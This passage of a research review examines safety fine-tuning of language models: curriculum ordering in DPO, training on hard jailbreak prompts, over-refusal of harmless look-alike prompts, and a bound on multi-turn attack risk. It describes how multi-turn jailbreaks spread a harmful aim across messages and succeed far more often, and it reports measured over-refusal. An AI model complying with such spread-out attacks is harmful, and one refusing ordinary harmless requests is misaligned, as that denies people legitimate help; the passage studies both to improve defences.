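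| Kind of request | Share of training prompts | Shuffled DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment or violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Fraud or deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware or cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
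| All categories below 5% of training | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All other categories | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The rate of harmful answers fell by 22 percentage points in the rare categories and 12 in the common ones, but the proportional reductions were similar, at 75% and 73%. The common group also includes prompts that the classifier labeled "other" or not clearly harmful, for which the rate stayed high (51.8% and 32.1%). Without them, the rate for common harms fell from 13.8% to 2.3%, a reduction of 84%.

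The larger gain in points therefore mostly reflects how much room for improvement shuffled DPO had left. It doesn't show that a curriculum is especially good at extending refusal to unfamiliar harms. Staged-Competence's absolute result on fraud is still impressive, since it cut harmful answers to 4.5% with only about 200 training pairs on the subject.

These figures probably come from one run per model. The category rates for Staged-Competence average 5.6% when weighted by the number of test prompts. This matches the first version's results and is well below the revised 9.9%. The pattern across categories may be less regular with more seeds.

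### Model size

In the first version, Kumar and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of three sizes. Staged-Competence reduced the harmful response rate by 1.5 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 13 points in the 4-billion model and 29 points in the 8-billion model. For attacks, the reductions were about 5 points in the smallest model and 26 to 27 points in the other two.

The gap grew because shuffled DPO did worse on the larger models. With Staged-Competence, harmful responses stayed between 2% and 8% at every model size. Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger models are more dangerous when poorly aligned, which would make curricula more valuable as models grow.

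Differences in how refusals were removed from these models could also explain the result. One developer removed them from the two smaller models, and another removed them from the 8-billion-parameter model with a method that may have made safety harder to restore. Three sizes in one model family are also too few to establish a trend, and pretraining studies usually find the opposite, that curricula help small models most.

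### Less data, and a different dataset

Kumar and colleagues report that Staged-Competence needs 75% of the data to match shuffled DPO. They removed pairs at random from each difficulty bucket, so the range of difficulty stayed the same. In a separate experiment, they built a larger dataset from BeaverTails, a public collection with several safe and unsafe responses to each prompt. The new dataset has 45,175 pairs, about four times as many as PiKacHHU, and shares no prompts with it. The table shows average harmful response rates on the three benchmarks, with one run per cell.

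| Training | Llama 3 8B, PiKacHHU | Qwen3 8B, PiKacHHU | Qwen3 8B, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% | 58.5% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| Staged-Competence, 75% of pairs | 10.3% | 16.1% | 20.8% |
| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% | 23.2% |

On PiKacHHU, the effect of having less data depended on the model. Llama did about as well with half the pairs as with all of them. Qwen's harmful response rate rose from 4.0% to 46.0%, which was worse than its rate with shuffled DPO on the full dataset. On BeaverTails, the amount of data hardly mattered. That dataset has almost ten pairs per prompt, so a random half probably still covers most prompts.

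The table also lacks shuffled DPO runs on 50% and 75% of the data. Without them, it is unclear whether training with the curriculum used the preference pairs more efficiently or whether the last quarter of the data added little under any method.

Llama improved less than Qwen on BeaverTails, with a harmful response rate of 72.2% under shuffled DPO and 65.6% under Staged-Competence. If easy-first training works partly by delaying faulty pairs, it should help more on noisy data. Kumar and colleagues consider BeaverTails noisier than their cleaned dataset because reward accuracy was only about 63%. Qwen's gain was larger on BeaverTails than in the first version's single runs on PiKacHHU (35 points against 29), but Llama's was smaller (7 against 12). These results neither confirm the prediction nor rule it out.

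For Llama, the dataset mattered far more than the schedule. The harmful response rate was near 24% after shuffled DPO on about 7,400 to 8,700 cleaned pairs, compared with 72% after training on 36,293 BeaverTails pairs. The datasets differ in other ways besides noise, but a developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from checking the labels than from sorting the pairs.

### Models that already refuse

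Developers rarely start from an abliterated model. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the ordinary versions of the three models, which had already been through safety training. After shuffled DPO, the harmful response rate was below 1% in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. SORRY-Bench left the most room:

| Model | Shuffled DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|
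| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 5.1% | 3.3% |

All three changes favor the curriculum, but each comes from a single run and is at most three points. The researchers say the result confirms that the method transfers to models that already have safety training. A more cautious reading is that it did these models no harm. The comparison used plain harmful prompts, but attacks would have been a better test because safety-trained models still fail on many of them.

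### Over-refusal and general ability

Over-refusal was a risk because every training pair preferred a safe response to an unsafe one, and none taught the model not to refuse harmless requests. XSTest measured over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. With shuffled DPO, Llama refused 0.1% of them, Qwen refused none and Yi refused 1.6%. With Staged-Competence, the rates were 0.3%, 0% and 1.1%.

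These results rule out indiscriminate refusal but are little help in detecting finer differences, since the abliterated models refused none of the prompts before training and refusal rates stayed close to zero under every method. Results can be very different on a harder test. When Gupta and colleagues trained two safety-tuned Llama models on difficult jailbreak prompts, refusals of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Nobody has measured Staged-Competence on prompts of that kind.

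The safety benchmarks may count some over-refusal as success. Their categories include political campaigning, unqualified professional advice and requests that are not clearly harmful, where many users would consider a careful answer more appropriate than a refusal. The reduction from 51.8% to 32.1% for requests that are not clearly harmful could therefore partly reflect over-refusal.

General ability declined slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across subjects, Staged-Competence scored 2.0 points below shuffled DPO on Llama, 0.9 below on Qwen and 3.0 below on Yi. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation of a text, Llama lost 3.2 points while the other two gained slightly. These declines fit the larger changes in log-probability, since a model that has moved further from its starting point could be expected to lose some ability.

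### Controls that would change the interpretation

None of the methods ordered the pairs from hard to easy, so the fixed list's advantage over shuffling might come from training on similar pairs together, in either direction. The reversed order would also differ less from easy-to-hard than it seems, because with five passes over the list, both orders repeat the same cycle. They differ mainly in what the model sees in the first pass and what it sees last.

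Easy-to-hard ordering may affect the model through recency, regardless of difficulty. If the margin score ranks pairs with brief refusals as hard, those pairs come last, and the model might refuse more readily because it was just trained on them. The reverse order would end with longer, more detailed safe responses. If training in that order made the model more willing to comply, recency would explain the results better than gradual learning.

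The study also lacks the controls proposed in the previous section for new reference models and for the growing pool's uneven sampling. The control for uneven sampling matters more, since the growing pool accounted for most of the gain. For new reference models, the closest existing comparison is between shuffled DPO and Curri-DPO, which gained 4.4 points from sorted buckets and new reference models together. Neither could have added more than that alone unless the other lowered the score.

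The baseline may also have been too weak. Kumar and colleagues used the same settings for every method so that any differences would come from the curriculum and not from tuning. But Hacohen and Weinshall found with image classifiers that fixed settings can favor a curriculum if the baseline's learning rate is too low. The model trained with shuffled DPO still gave harmful answers to almost a quarter of plain harmful requests, which suggests that it could have been trained harder. A higher learning rate or a lower $\beta$ might have closed part of the gap. Gao and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of Kumar and colleagues' value, in their experiments on general helpfulness, where sorting easy pairs made little difference.

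The results are also limited to LoRA, which here trained only small matrices added to two parts of each attention layer. Training all the weights would give a model more freedom to overwrite what it learned early. Kumar and colleagues list full-weight training as untested, along with models larger than 9 billion parameters.

### Reversed order in reward models

The closest tests of a hard-to-easy order come from work on reward models. *mR3* (2025) compared random, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order for a multilingual reward model, but didn't test safety. It measured difficulty mainly by how often another language model judged an example correctly. Easy-to-hard order worked best on a validation set of general preferences, and the main experiments used it.

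*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) did include harmlessness. Its method trains a reward model on preference pairs and then uses it for reinforcement learning. The pairs come in three levels of difficulty:

- Easy pairs contain one response that the researchers prompted to be harmless and one that they prompted to be harmful.
- Medium pairs combine a prompted response with an ordinary one.
- Hard pairs contain two ordinary responses, and a larger model chooses the better one.

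The researchers divided the medium level in two, which gave four stages, and changed only the order of the stages. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model on 1,000 prompts. These are the shares it judged more harmless:

| Order of stages | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Random | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
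| Hard to easy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Easy-to-hard order beat random order at all three model sizes, including one much larger than any that Kumar and colleagues trained. But the random condition shuffled only the stages, not the individual pairs, so each kind of pair still appeared in a block. The table doesn't include ordinary training on a full mixture.

Recency may again explain the result. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score ordinary responses. The easy-to-hard order ends with pairs of ordinary responses, while the reversed order ends with exaggerated examples that the reward model will rarely have to score. Recency could also explain the result of Bengio and colleagues' experiment with shapes.

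Another experiment in *Curriculum-RLAIF* comes closer to a fair test. It used only pairs of ordinary responses and either trained on them conventionally or sorted them from easy to hard by one of three difficulty scores. Every method used the same number of pairs, and the researchers averaged five runs. The results for harmlessness were as follows:

| Training on pairs of ordinary responses | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
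|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Sorted by the reward model being trained | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Sorted by a larger reward model | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Sorted by DPO's implicit reward | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Standard deviations ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. All three scores improved on conventional training for the 2-billion-parameter model. For the two larger models, the differences ranged from −0.03 to +0.03, and sorting by the larger reward model did slightly worse than not sorting.

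## Hard jailbreak prompts, harmless look-alikes and over-refusal

Gupta and colleagues trained on the hardest jailbreak prompts first, whereas most curricula start with easy examples. They also used harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks to measure over-refusal much more closely than the DPO studies did.

### Training on the hardest prompts first

They used two safety-trained Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion (8B and 3B below). Filtering 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, the *WildTeaming at Scale* collection, by harmful rate as described earlier left a pool of 2,388 for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. From each pool they built five training sets:

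- Hard: the whole pool, from the highest harmful rate to the lowest
- Random: the same pool in random order
- Control: an equal number of plain harmless prompts
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard sequence, with a look-alike after every jailbreak prompt
- Random-Mixed: the Random sequence, with the same look-alikes in the same positions

For each jailbreak prompt, Gupta and colleagues randomly picked one of the model's own safe answers as the target and reused it in every set that contained the prompt. The targets for the harmless look-alikes were answers the model had given without refusing. Differences between the Hard and Random models therefore can't come from better or worse target responses.

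Each run made one pass through its file, in batches of ten and without shuffling. The published results come from the halfway point, when the Hard model had trained on the hardest half of the pool. Gupta and colleagues chose the halfway cutoff because the remaining prompts are nearly all easy. For the 8B model, 76% of the prompts in the easier half had drawn at most 3 harmful answers in 64 attempts. They acknowledge as a weakness that they chose the cutoff after looking at the distribution of difficulty.

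The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's test prompts, the refusal rate on its look-alikes, and the refusal rate on plain harmless prompts from another dataset.

| Training set | 8B: attack success | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: plain harmless refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: plain harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
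| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

After the 8B model was trained on jailbreak prompts alone, attacks rarely succeeded, but the model refused about four in five harmless look-alikes and a third of plain harmless prompts. The same amount of training on plain harmless prompts raised look-alike refusals by only 10 percentage points, so most of the increase came from the jailbreak prompts.

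Adding harmless look-alikes removed much of this over-refusal but raised attack success by 2 to 6 points. *WildTeaming at Scale* had already shown in a 2024 comparison that harmless data reduces over-refusal. Over-refusal fell much further there, perhaps because the dataset was much larger.

In Gupta and colleagues' table, the models trained on jailbreaks alone are safer, while the mixed models refuse less. The paper therefore overstates the result when it calls the mixed models strictly better than the others on the combination of attack success and over-refusal. Most developers would still prefer the mixed models, because an assistant that refuses 84% of these harmless prompts is of little use to anyone writing fiction or role-play.

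### The hardest half against a random half

When the training mix included harmless look-alikes, training on the hardest half of the pool instead of a random half lowered attack success by about 3 points on both models, but raised over-refusal by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B. Without look-alikes, attack success was already so low that the choice of prompts hardly mattered.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that a random half, which includes milder jailbreaks, teaches finer distinctions. The hard prompts might also simply push the model further toward refusal, much as a larger weight on refusals would. A straight line between the Random and Random-Mixed results gives a rough check. On that line, an 8B model with an attack success rate of 5.1% would refuse about 58% of look-alikes, compared with 49% for Hard-Mixed. For the 3B model, the figures are 75% and 66%. Hard prompts therefore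 seem to do slightly better than a simple shift toward refusal would. But the true trade-off may be curved, and a random half with somewhat fewer look-alikes could be just as good.

Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unknown how much the results would change with another random seed. The percentages are consistent with a look-alike test of only 210 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about 3 points. Sampling error of that size is too small to explain the 19-point gap, and both models show a gap in the same direction on a second set of look-alikes (51.2% against 39.8% for the 8B model).

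This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of order, because at the halfway point the Hard and Random models have trained on different prompts, with only about half in common. Based on the published distribution for the 8B model, the average harmful rate is roughly 38% in the hardest half of the prompts and 21% in a random half. The hardest-first order within the Hard half could also contribute to the results, but its effect can't be separated from that of prompt selection. There was no easy-first run, and at the halfway point it would also have tested selection, because it would have trained on the easiest half.

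The experiment could still have tested the effect of order, because by the end of the pass the Hard and Random models would have trained on the same prompts in a different order. Gupta and colleagues saved their models every 50 prompts but report only the halfway results. Even the final results would need careful interpretation, because the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to zero. The first half of such a run gets about 82% of the summed learning rate, so the hardest prompts would have had by far the largest updates in the Hard run.

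### How harmless phrases become cues for refusal

Training on harmful prompts can make a model refuse harmless ones because, as Xue and colleagues point out, most of the text in a harmful prompt is harmless. One of their examples asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" are innocent, but the model is trained to refuse the whole prompt and can come to associate every part of it with refusing. Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

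To measure the effect, they used the cleaned-up training prompts described earlier. GPT-4o wrote these and also had to be willing to answer them, as a check that they really were harmless. It then reworded each one at three distances from the original:

- Level 1 uses different words but keeps every object, event and action.
- Level 2 may drop one of them.
- Level 3 may drop as many as it likes.

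In the earlier locked filing cabinet example, the level 1 version is still about getting documents out of an office cabinet legally and securely, while the level 3 version is only about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

The table shows the share of these prompts that two models refused. The Llama 2 model was trained on responses that start by complying and then refuse, as in Qi and colleagues' remedy for shallow alignment.

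| Test prompts | Llama 3, untrained | Llama 3, harmful only | Llama 3, with harmless data | Llama 2, untrained | Llama 2, harmful only | Llama 2, with harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up prompt | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 92.0% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

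"Untrained" here means before this round of safety training. Refusals become less common as the wording moves away from the training prompts, as the explanation predicts. The Llama 3 results are cleaner evidence because that model refused almost none of the prompts beforehand, whereas Llama 2 already refused more of the close rewordings than of the distant ones. Training with harmless data raised Llama 2's refusal rate by 45 to 50 percentage points at every level except the last, where it rose by 29.

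The pattern also appears in Llama 2's internal activations, which Xue and colleagues compared for ordinary harmless questions and for the triggers. The harmless questions that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This is only a correlation, but it fits the rewording results.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the same spread in terms of gradients. If a model takes one small step on prompt $x$ with target $y$, the log-probabilities of its first output token for another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

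$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the error signal on the training prompt, and $A$ converts raw outputs into log-probabilities. $K$ measures how much the gradients for the two prompts overlap. If $K$ is large, teaching the model to refuse $x$ also teaches it to refuse $x'$.

Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts during safety fine-tuning. The overlap between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high from start to finish. Ordinary safety training, with refusals and general harmless examples but no look-alikes, did not separate the two.

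### Choosing harmless examples near the boundary

If over-refusal comes from phrases in the harmful prompts, harmless training data should contain those same phrases. Xue and colleagues therefore used 248 cleaned-up prompts, with real answers, in place of about 22,000 general instructions. On the uncensored Llama 3 the two choices compare as follows:

| Test | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
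|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Difficult look-alikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked far better against over-refusal, using about a ninetieth of the data, but reduced safety somewhat. In these runs, refusals with Xue and colleagues' method were above the starting level on all five tests of harmless prompts, although they write that it brings refusals below that level.

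They also built harmless data from the level 2 and level 3 rewordings, a useful control because it varies how closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones without using a large general dataset. Refusals of everyday questions rose from 21.1% with the original cleaned-up prompts to 54.6% with level 2 and 60.3% with level 3, which is no better than the result from 22,000 general examples. Almost all the benefit came from harmless prompts that nearly copied the harmful ones.

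A different method searches for harmless prompts near a model's own boundary between answering and refusing. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) makes the idea of a boundary concrete with pairs of prompts on the same topic that differ only in intent, like the questions about breaking into a house and breaking into publishing. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, look for it in the model's activations. Their method, RASS, starts with harmful prompts and has a language model rewrite each one into several that sound risky but are harmless. It then computes a direction $v$ in a compressed map of the activations, from the average harmful prompt to the average harmless prompt that several models refuse. The score of a candidate $\tau$, rewritten from the harmful prompt $s$, is

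$$\text{score}(\tau) = \frac{\big(g(\tau) - g(s)\big)^\top v}{\lVert g(\tau) - g(s) \rVert}$$

where $g$ gives a prompt's position on the map and $v$ has length 1. A high score means that the rewriting moved the prompt toward the region where models tend to refuse harmless requests. Scoring takes one forward pass per prompt, so the model doesn't have to write an answer and no judge has to read it.

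RASS finds refused prompts much more effectively for some models than for others. Llama 2 7B refused 61% of the selected English prompts and 6% of the unselected ones. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 2.1% of the selected prompts and 1.6% of the unselected ones.

Pan and colleagues then used 2,400 selected prompts for DPO, with GPT-4o's answer as the preferred response and the model's own as the rejected one. They compared this with DPO on randomly chosen look-alikes. The table shows the share of look-alikes refused on two benchmarks. They built one of these, MORBench, with the same method they used to select the training prompts.

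| Model and test | Before DPO | Random look-alikes | Look-alikes near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MORBench | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2, OR-Bench | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, MORBench | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, OR-Bench | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

Boundary prompts reduced refusals at least roughly twice as much as random ones in all four comparisons, but the reductions were only 0.8 to 2.8 points. OR-Bench has about 1,300 difficult look-alikes, so a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.4 points, about the size of the difference between boundary and random selection. Pan and colleagues also give no safety scores after DPO, so the model may also have become more willing to answer harmful requests.

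How the pairs were built may explain why so little changed. If the training prompts are like those in MORBench, Llama 2 refuses about a third of them and Qwen about a quarter. For the rest, the rejected response is an ordinary answer, so the pair teaches the model to prefer GPT-4o's style instead of teaching it not to refuse. Keeping only the prompts that the model refused would have been a stronger test of boundary selection.

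### Before, between or after

Suppose a developer has chosen the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes. A small calculation shows how forgetting should affect the order in which to use them.

Give the model one score for harmful prompts and one for look-alikes, where a positive score means refusal. Training should bring the first to +1 and the second to −1, and both start at 0. Because the two kinds of prompt are similar, moving either score by some amount moves the other by $k$ times that amount in the same direction. Training on look-alikes first brings their score to −1 and drags the score for harmful prompts down to $-k$. Raising that score to +1 then takes a move of $1+k$, which leaves the look-alikes at

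$$-1 + k(1+k) = -(1 - k - k^2)$$

With $k = 0.3$, the look-alikes keep 61% of their margin. With $k = 0.5$ they keep 25%, and above about 0.62 their score turns positive, so the model refuses them again. If the training order is reversed, the harmful prompts lose their margin in the same way, and the model eventually answers them. Alternating between the two kinds of prompt in small steps can reach both targets for any $k$ below 1, but the training required grows in proportion to $1/(1-k)$ as the prompts become more alike.

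The calculation assumes that $k$ is fixed and that each kind of prompt is a single point. Neither is true of a real model, but the calculation gives three predictions that can be compared with existing experiments.

Chat models train on a great deal of harmless data before any new safety data, but this gives them little protection against over-refusal. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five chat models that can use Arabic on only harmful prompts and refusals. After ten updates of 32 examples each, three of the models refused at least 96% of about 10,800 harmless prompts. Before this training, those three had refused 10% to 29%. The other two refused more than 80% within 30 updates. Training on harmless look-alikes immediately before the harmful prompts might protect models better than general training does, but a few hundred refusals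 would probably undo much of the benefit.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in sequence: programming, German summaries and science questions. Averaged over all six task orders, harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, while refusals of difficult look-alikes fell from 72.4% to 12.3%. Both changes are in the predicted direction. None of this data resembled jailbreaks, and a final stage of look-alikes could erode refusal faster because its gradients overlap more with those of harmful prompts.

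The effect of harmless data on refusal depends on the kind of data, but studies disagree about whether task-specific data weakens it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a set of general instructions weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs on seven chat models, raising harmful compliance by a median of 22 points, while task-specific data mostly left refusal intact. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, task-specific data weakened refusal.

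In Gupta and colleagues' mixed runs, jailbreak prompts and harmless look-alikes strictly alternate. But each batch of ten contains five of each, and every update averages over the whole batch, so the method is much closer to a shuffled mixture with equal proportions than to an alternating schedule. Ordinary shuffling would also give five of each per batch on average, and there is no reason to expect a very different result from it.

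Mixing the data does not remove the trade-off between harmful answers and over-refusal either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless look-alikes with answers to each task's 5,000 examples. On Mistral 7B, harmful answers fell from 52.1% before any fine-tuning to 1.0% after all three tasks, but refusals of difficult look-alikes rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. A variant used equal numbers of both kinds and also kept the model close to its original outputs. In one task order, this lowered look-alike refusals by 11 points and raised harmful answers by 6. In the other, it lowered refusals by 15 points and raised harmful answers by 1. Developers who mix the data still have to choose the proportions, and the choice has large effects.

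The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) selected safety examples that contained clear refusals and together covered a wide range of harms. Adding them to harmless fine-tuning data reduced harmfulness by up to 41% with only 0.05% more training data.

### Experiments that tried to vary the order

Zbib and colleagues came closest to comparing the three arrangements directly. They ordered supervised training files in four ways: harmless examples first, refusals first, the two interleaved, or everything at random. They tested each order on five models with three proportions of refusals (5%, 10% and 20%), and measured how far the refusal rate on harmful prompts exceeded the rate on harmless ones. Based on their published rates, interleaved, random and refusals-first files each had the largest gap in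 4 of the 15 cases and harmless-first files in 3, which is almost exactly what chance would give.

The training software reshuffled the examples by default, so they may not have been used in the order they appeared in the file. Zbib and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about order. Their result is therefore not evidence that order doesn't matter.

Some runs differed widely. When refusals made up 20% of the training data, one model refused 12.2% of harmless prompts after training on the refusals-first file and 23.2% after training on the randomly ordered one. Repeating selected settings with new random seeds changed this rate by well under one percentage point, so something other than the seed probably differed between the two runs. The researchers did not keep exact example counts for each mixture, and the amount of training may have varied.

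The largest gap appeared in DPO, where Llama 3 refused 29.5% of harmless prompts after one run labeled harmless-first and 74.8% after the run labeled harmful-first. Each figure comes from a single run, again without control over the actual order of the examples. The harmless pairs in those runs compared two helpful answers and taught the model nothing about refusing. When Zbib and colleagues replaced the rejected answer in these pairs with a refusal, Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed between 31.2% and 31.5% across the three file orders they tried. If order did cause the earlier gap, pairs that directly discourage needless refusals may make training less sensitive to order.

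For future work, Gupta and colleagues propose a curriculum that starts with look-alikes and then adds harmful prompts of increasing difficulty. Nobody has tested it in that form. The calculation above suggests keeping look-alikes in the mix after introducing the harmful prompts.

Lu and colleagues tested a related idea by adding a stage before safety fine-tuning that trained the model to tell 250 harmless look-alikes from 500 harmful prompts. The model wrote no responses in this stage. A contrastive loss pushed the activations for the two kinds of prompt apart at a middle layer, while the later layers stayed frozen. The aim was to lower $k$ in the calculation before refusal training began. They compared this method with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with a version that mixed the same 250 look-alikes into the fine-tuning data.

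| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes refused, ordinary training | 28% | 66% | 41% |
| Look-alikes refused, look-alikes mixed in | 31% | 47% | 41% |
| Look-alikes refused, separate stage first | 17% | 29% | 15% |
| Unsafe answers, ordinary training | 28% | 5% | 7% |
| Unsafe answers, look-alikes mixed in | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Unsafe answers, separate stage first | 19% | 6% | 9% |

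The separate stage reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench (the look-alikes in the table) much more than mixing did, at about the same level of safety. But it lowered answer quality on the two larger models, whose answers a judge preferred to the ordinary model's only 46% of the time. When Lu and colleagues measured the gradient overlap again after the new stage, it had dropped substantially, as intended.

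This is the best result so far for training on look-alikes first, but the staged and mixed versions differ in more than order. The separate stage also uses a different loss, 500 additional harmful prompts and more training. In the mixed version, look-alikes made up little more than 1% of the data, far less than the half that Gupta and colleagues used. A run that trained the model to answer the look-alikes first, but without using the contrastive loss, would have shown whether the early stage or the loss was responsible.

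Experiments with toy models also suggest that the pretraining curriculum affects how far refusal spreads beyond the task it was trained on. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small networks on two copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one. Networks with a balanced pretraining curriculum refused the other task much more often than those with an imbalanced one. Only 22 of the 100 balanced networks had learned both tasks well enough to be included, compared with all 100 of the imbalanced networks, so the two groups may not be fully comparable.

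A convincing test would train on the same harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in both block orders and shuffled, with several seeds and a constant learning rate. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) uses almost this design on general instruction data, with 30 runs for each block order and 30 shuffled. It predicts the better order from how much training on each source improves results on the other. The prediction held in three of seven comparisons, failed in one, and was inconclusive in the other three. In one pair, training on the more useful source last beat shuffling by 7.75 points. Block order can therefore matter a good deal in fine-tuning, and separate blocks sometimes work better than shuffling, but a simple rule about which data should come last may not hold for every pair of datasets.

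## From single requests to multi-turn conversations

An attacker can spread a harmful aim over several messages, none of which looks harmful alone. Prompt F in the earlier example does this by moving from how locks work to the neighbour's door. An easy-to-hard curriculum would put such conversations last. That order makes sense if the safety a model learns on single requests helps it learn to handle these conversations.

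Existing models are much more vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation than to single requests. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on the ordinary, safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Two single-turn attacks succeeded 18.6% and 2.5% of the time, while seven multi-turn attacks succeeded 40% to 92% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from the number of attempts, because a multi-turn attack counts as successful if any reply is harmful. If each reply has a probability $p$ of being harmful when no earlier reply was, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $T$ turns is $1-(1-p)^T$. For $p$ = 2%, that is 18% after 10 turns and 76% after 70. The most successful of the seven attacks, from *X-Teaming* (2025), drew about 70 replies from the model for each harmful goal. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work that recovered much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks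 by trying many variations of a single-turn attack.

### When safety on single requests carries over

Li and colleagues define the risk of a conversation, $\mathcal{R}_T$, as the expected number of harmful replies in $T$ turns. They prove that a low training loss on single prompts does not limit this risk. If the attacker's first message is longer than every training prompt, no point in the conversation matches the training data. Two models could then behave identically on all the training prompts while one gives a harmful reply at every turn and the other gives none. The same argument applies to any finite training set, including one made of conversations. Any guarantee therefore needs assumptions about how behavior on the training data carries over to new conversations.

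Their assumptions compare two points at which the model is about to write a token. One is a point $c$ in the attacker's conversation where the next token could be harmful. The other, $\bar{c}$, is a point in the training data where the request had the same harmful intent. $Q(c)$ is the total probability of harmful next tokens at $c$. The result depends on four quantities:

- Suppression, $\Delta$: training has cut the harmful probability at the training point to at most $e^{-\Delta}$ of its old value.
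- Slack, $\varepsilon$: moving between the training point and the conversation can raise the harmful probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.
- Coverage, $\rho$: the share of the total risk at points that have such a match in the training data.
- Leakage, $L$: any increase in harmful probability at the remaining points.

For a covered point, three steps link the new model's behavior in the conversation to the old model's:

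$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q_{\text{new}}(\bar{c}) \le e^{\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{old}}(\bar{c}) \le e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{old}}(c)$$

The slack counts twice because the argument moves from the conversation to the training data and back. Adding up all the points gives the bound:

$$\mathcal{R}_T \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B + L$$

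Here $B$ is the risk budget, the sum of the old model's probabilities of harm over the conversation. Without leakage, the bound is lower than the budget only if some of the risk is covered and the suppression is more than twice the slack.

With a coverage of 0.8, a suppression of 2, a slack of 0.5 and no leakage, harmful probabilities on the training prompts fall to 13.5% of their old values. In the conversation, they are only guaranteed to fall to $e^{-1}$, or 36.8%. This 63.2% reduction applies to four fifths of the budget, so 49.4% of the budget remains. The table shows the result for other values.

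| Coverage | Suppression | Slack | Share of the budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
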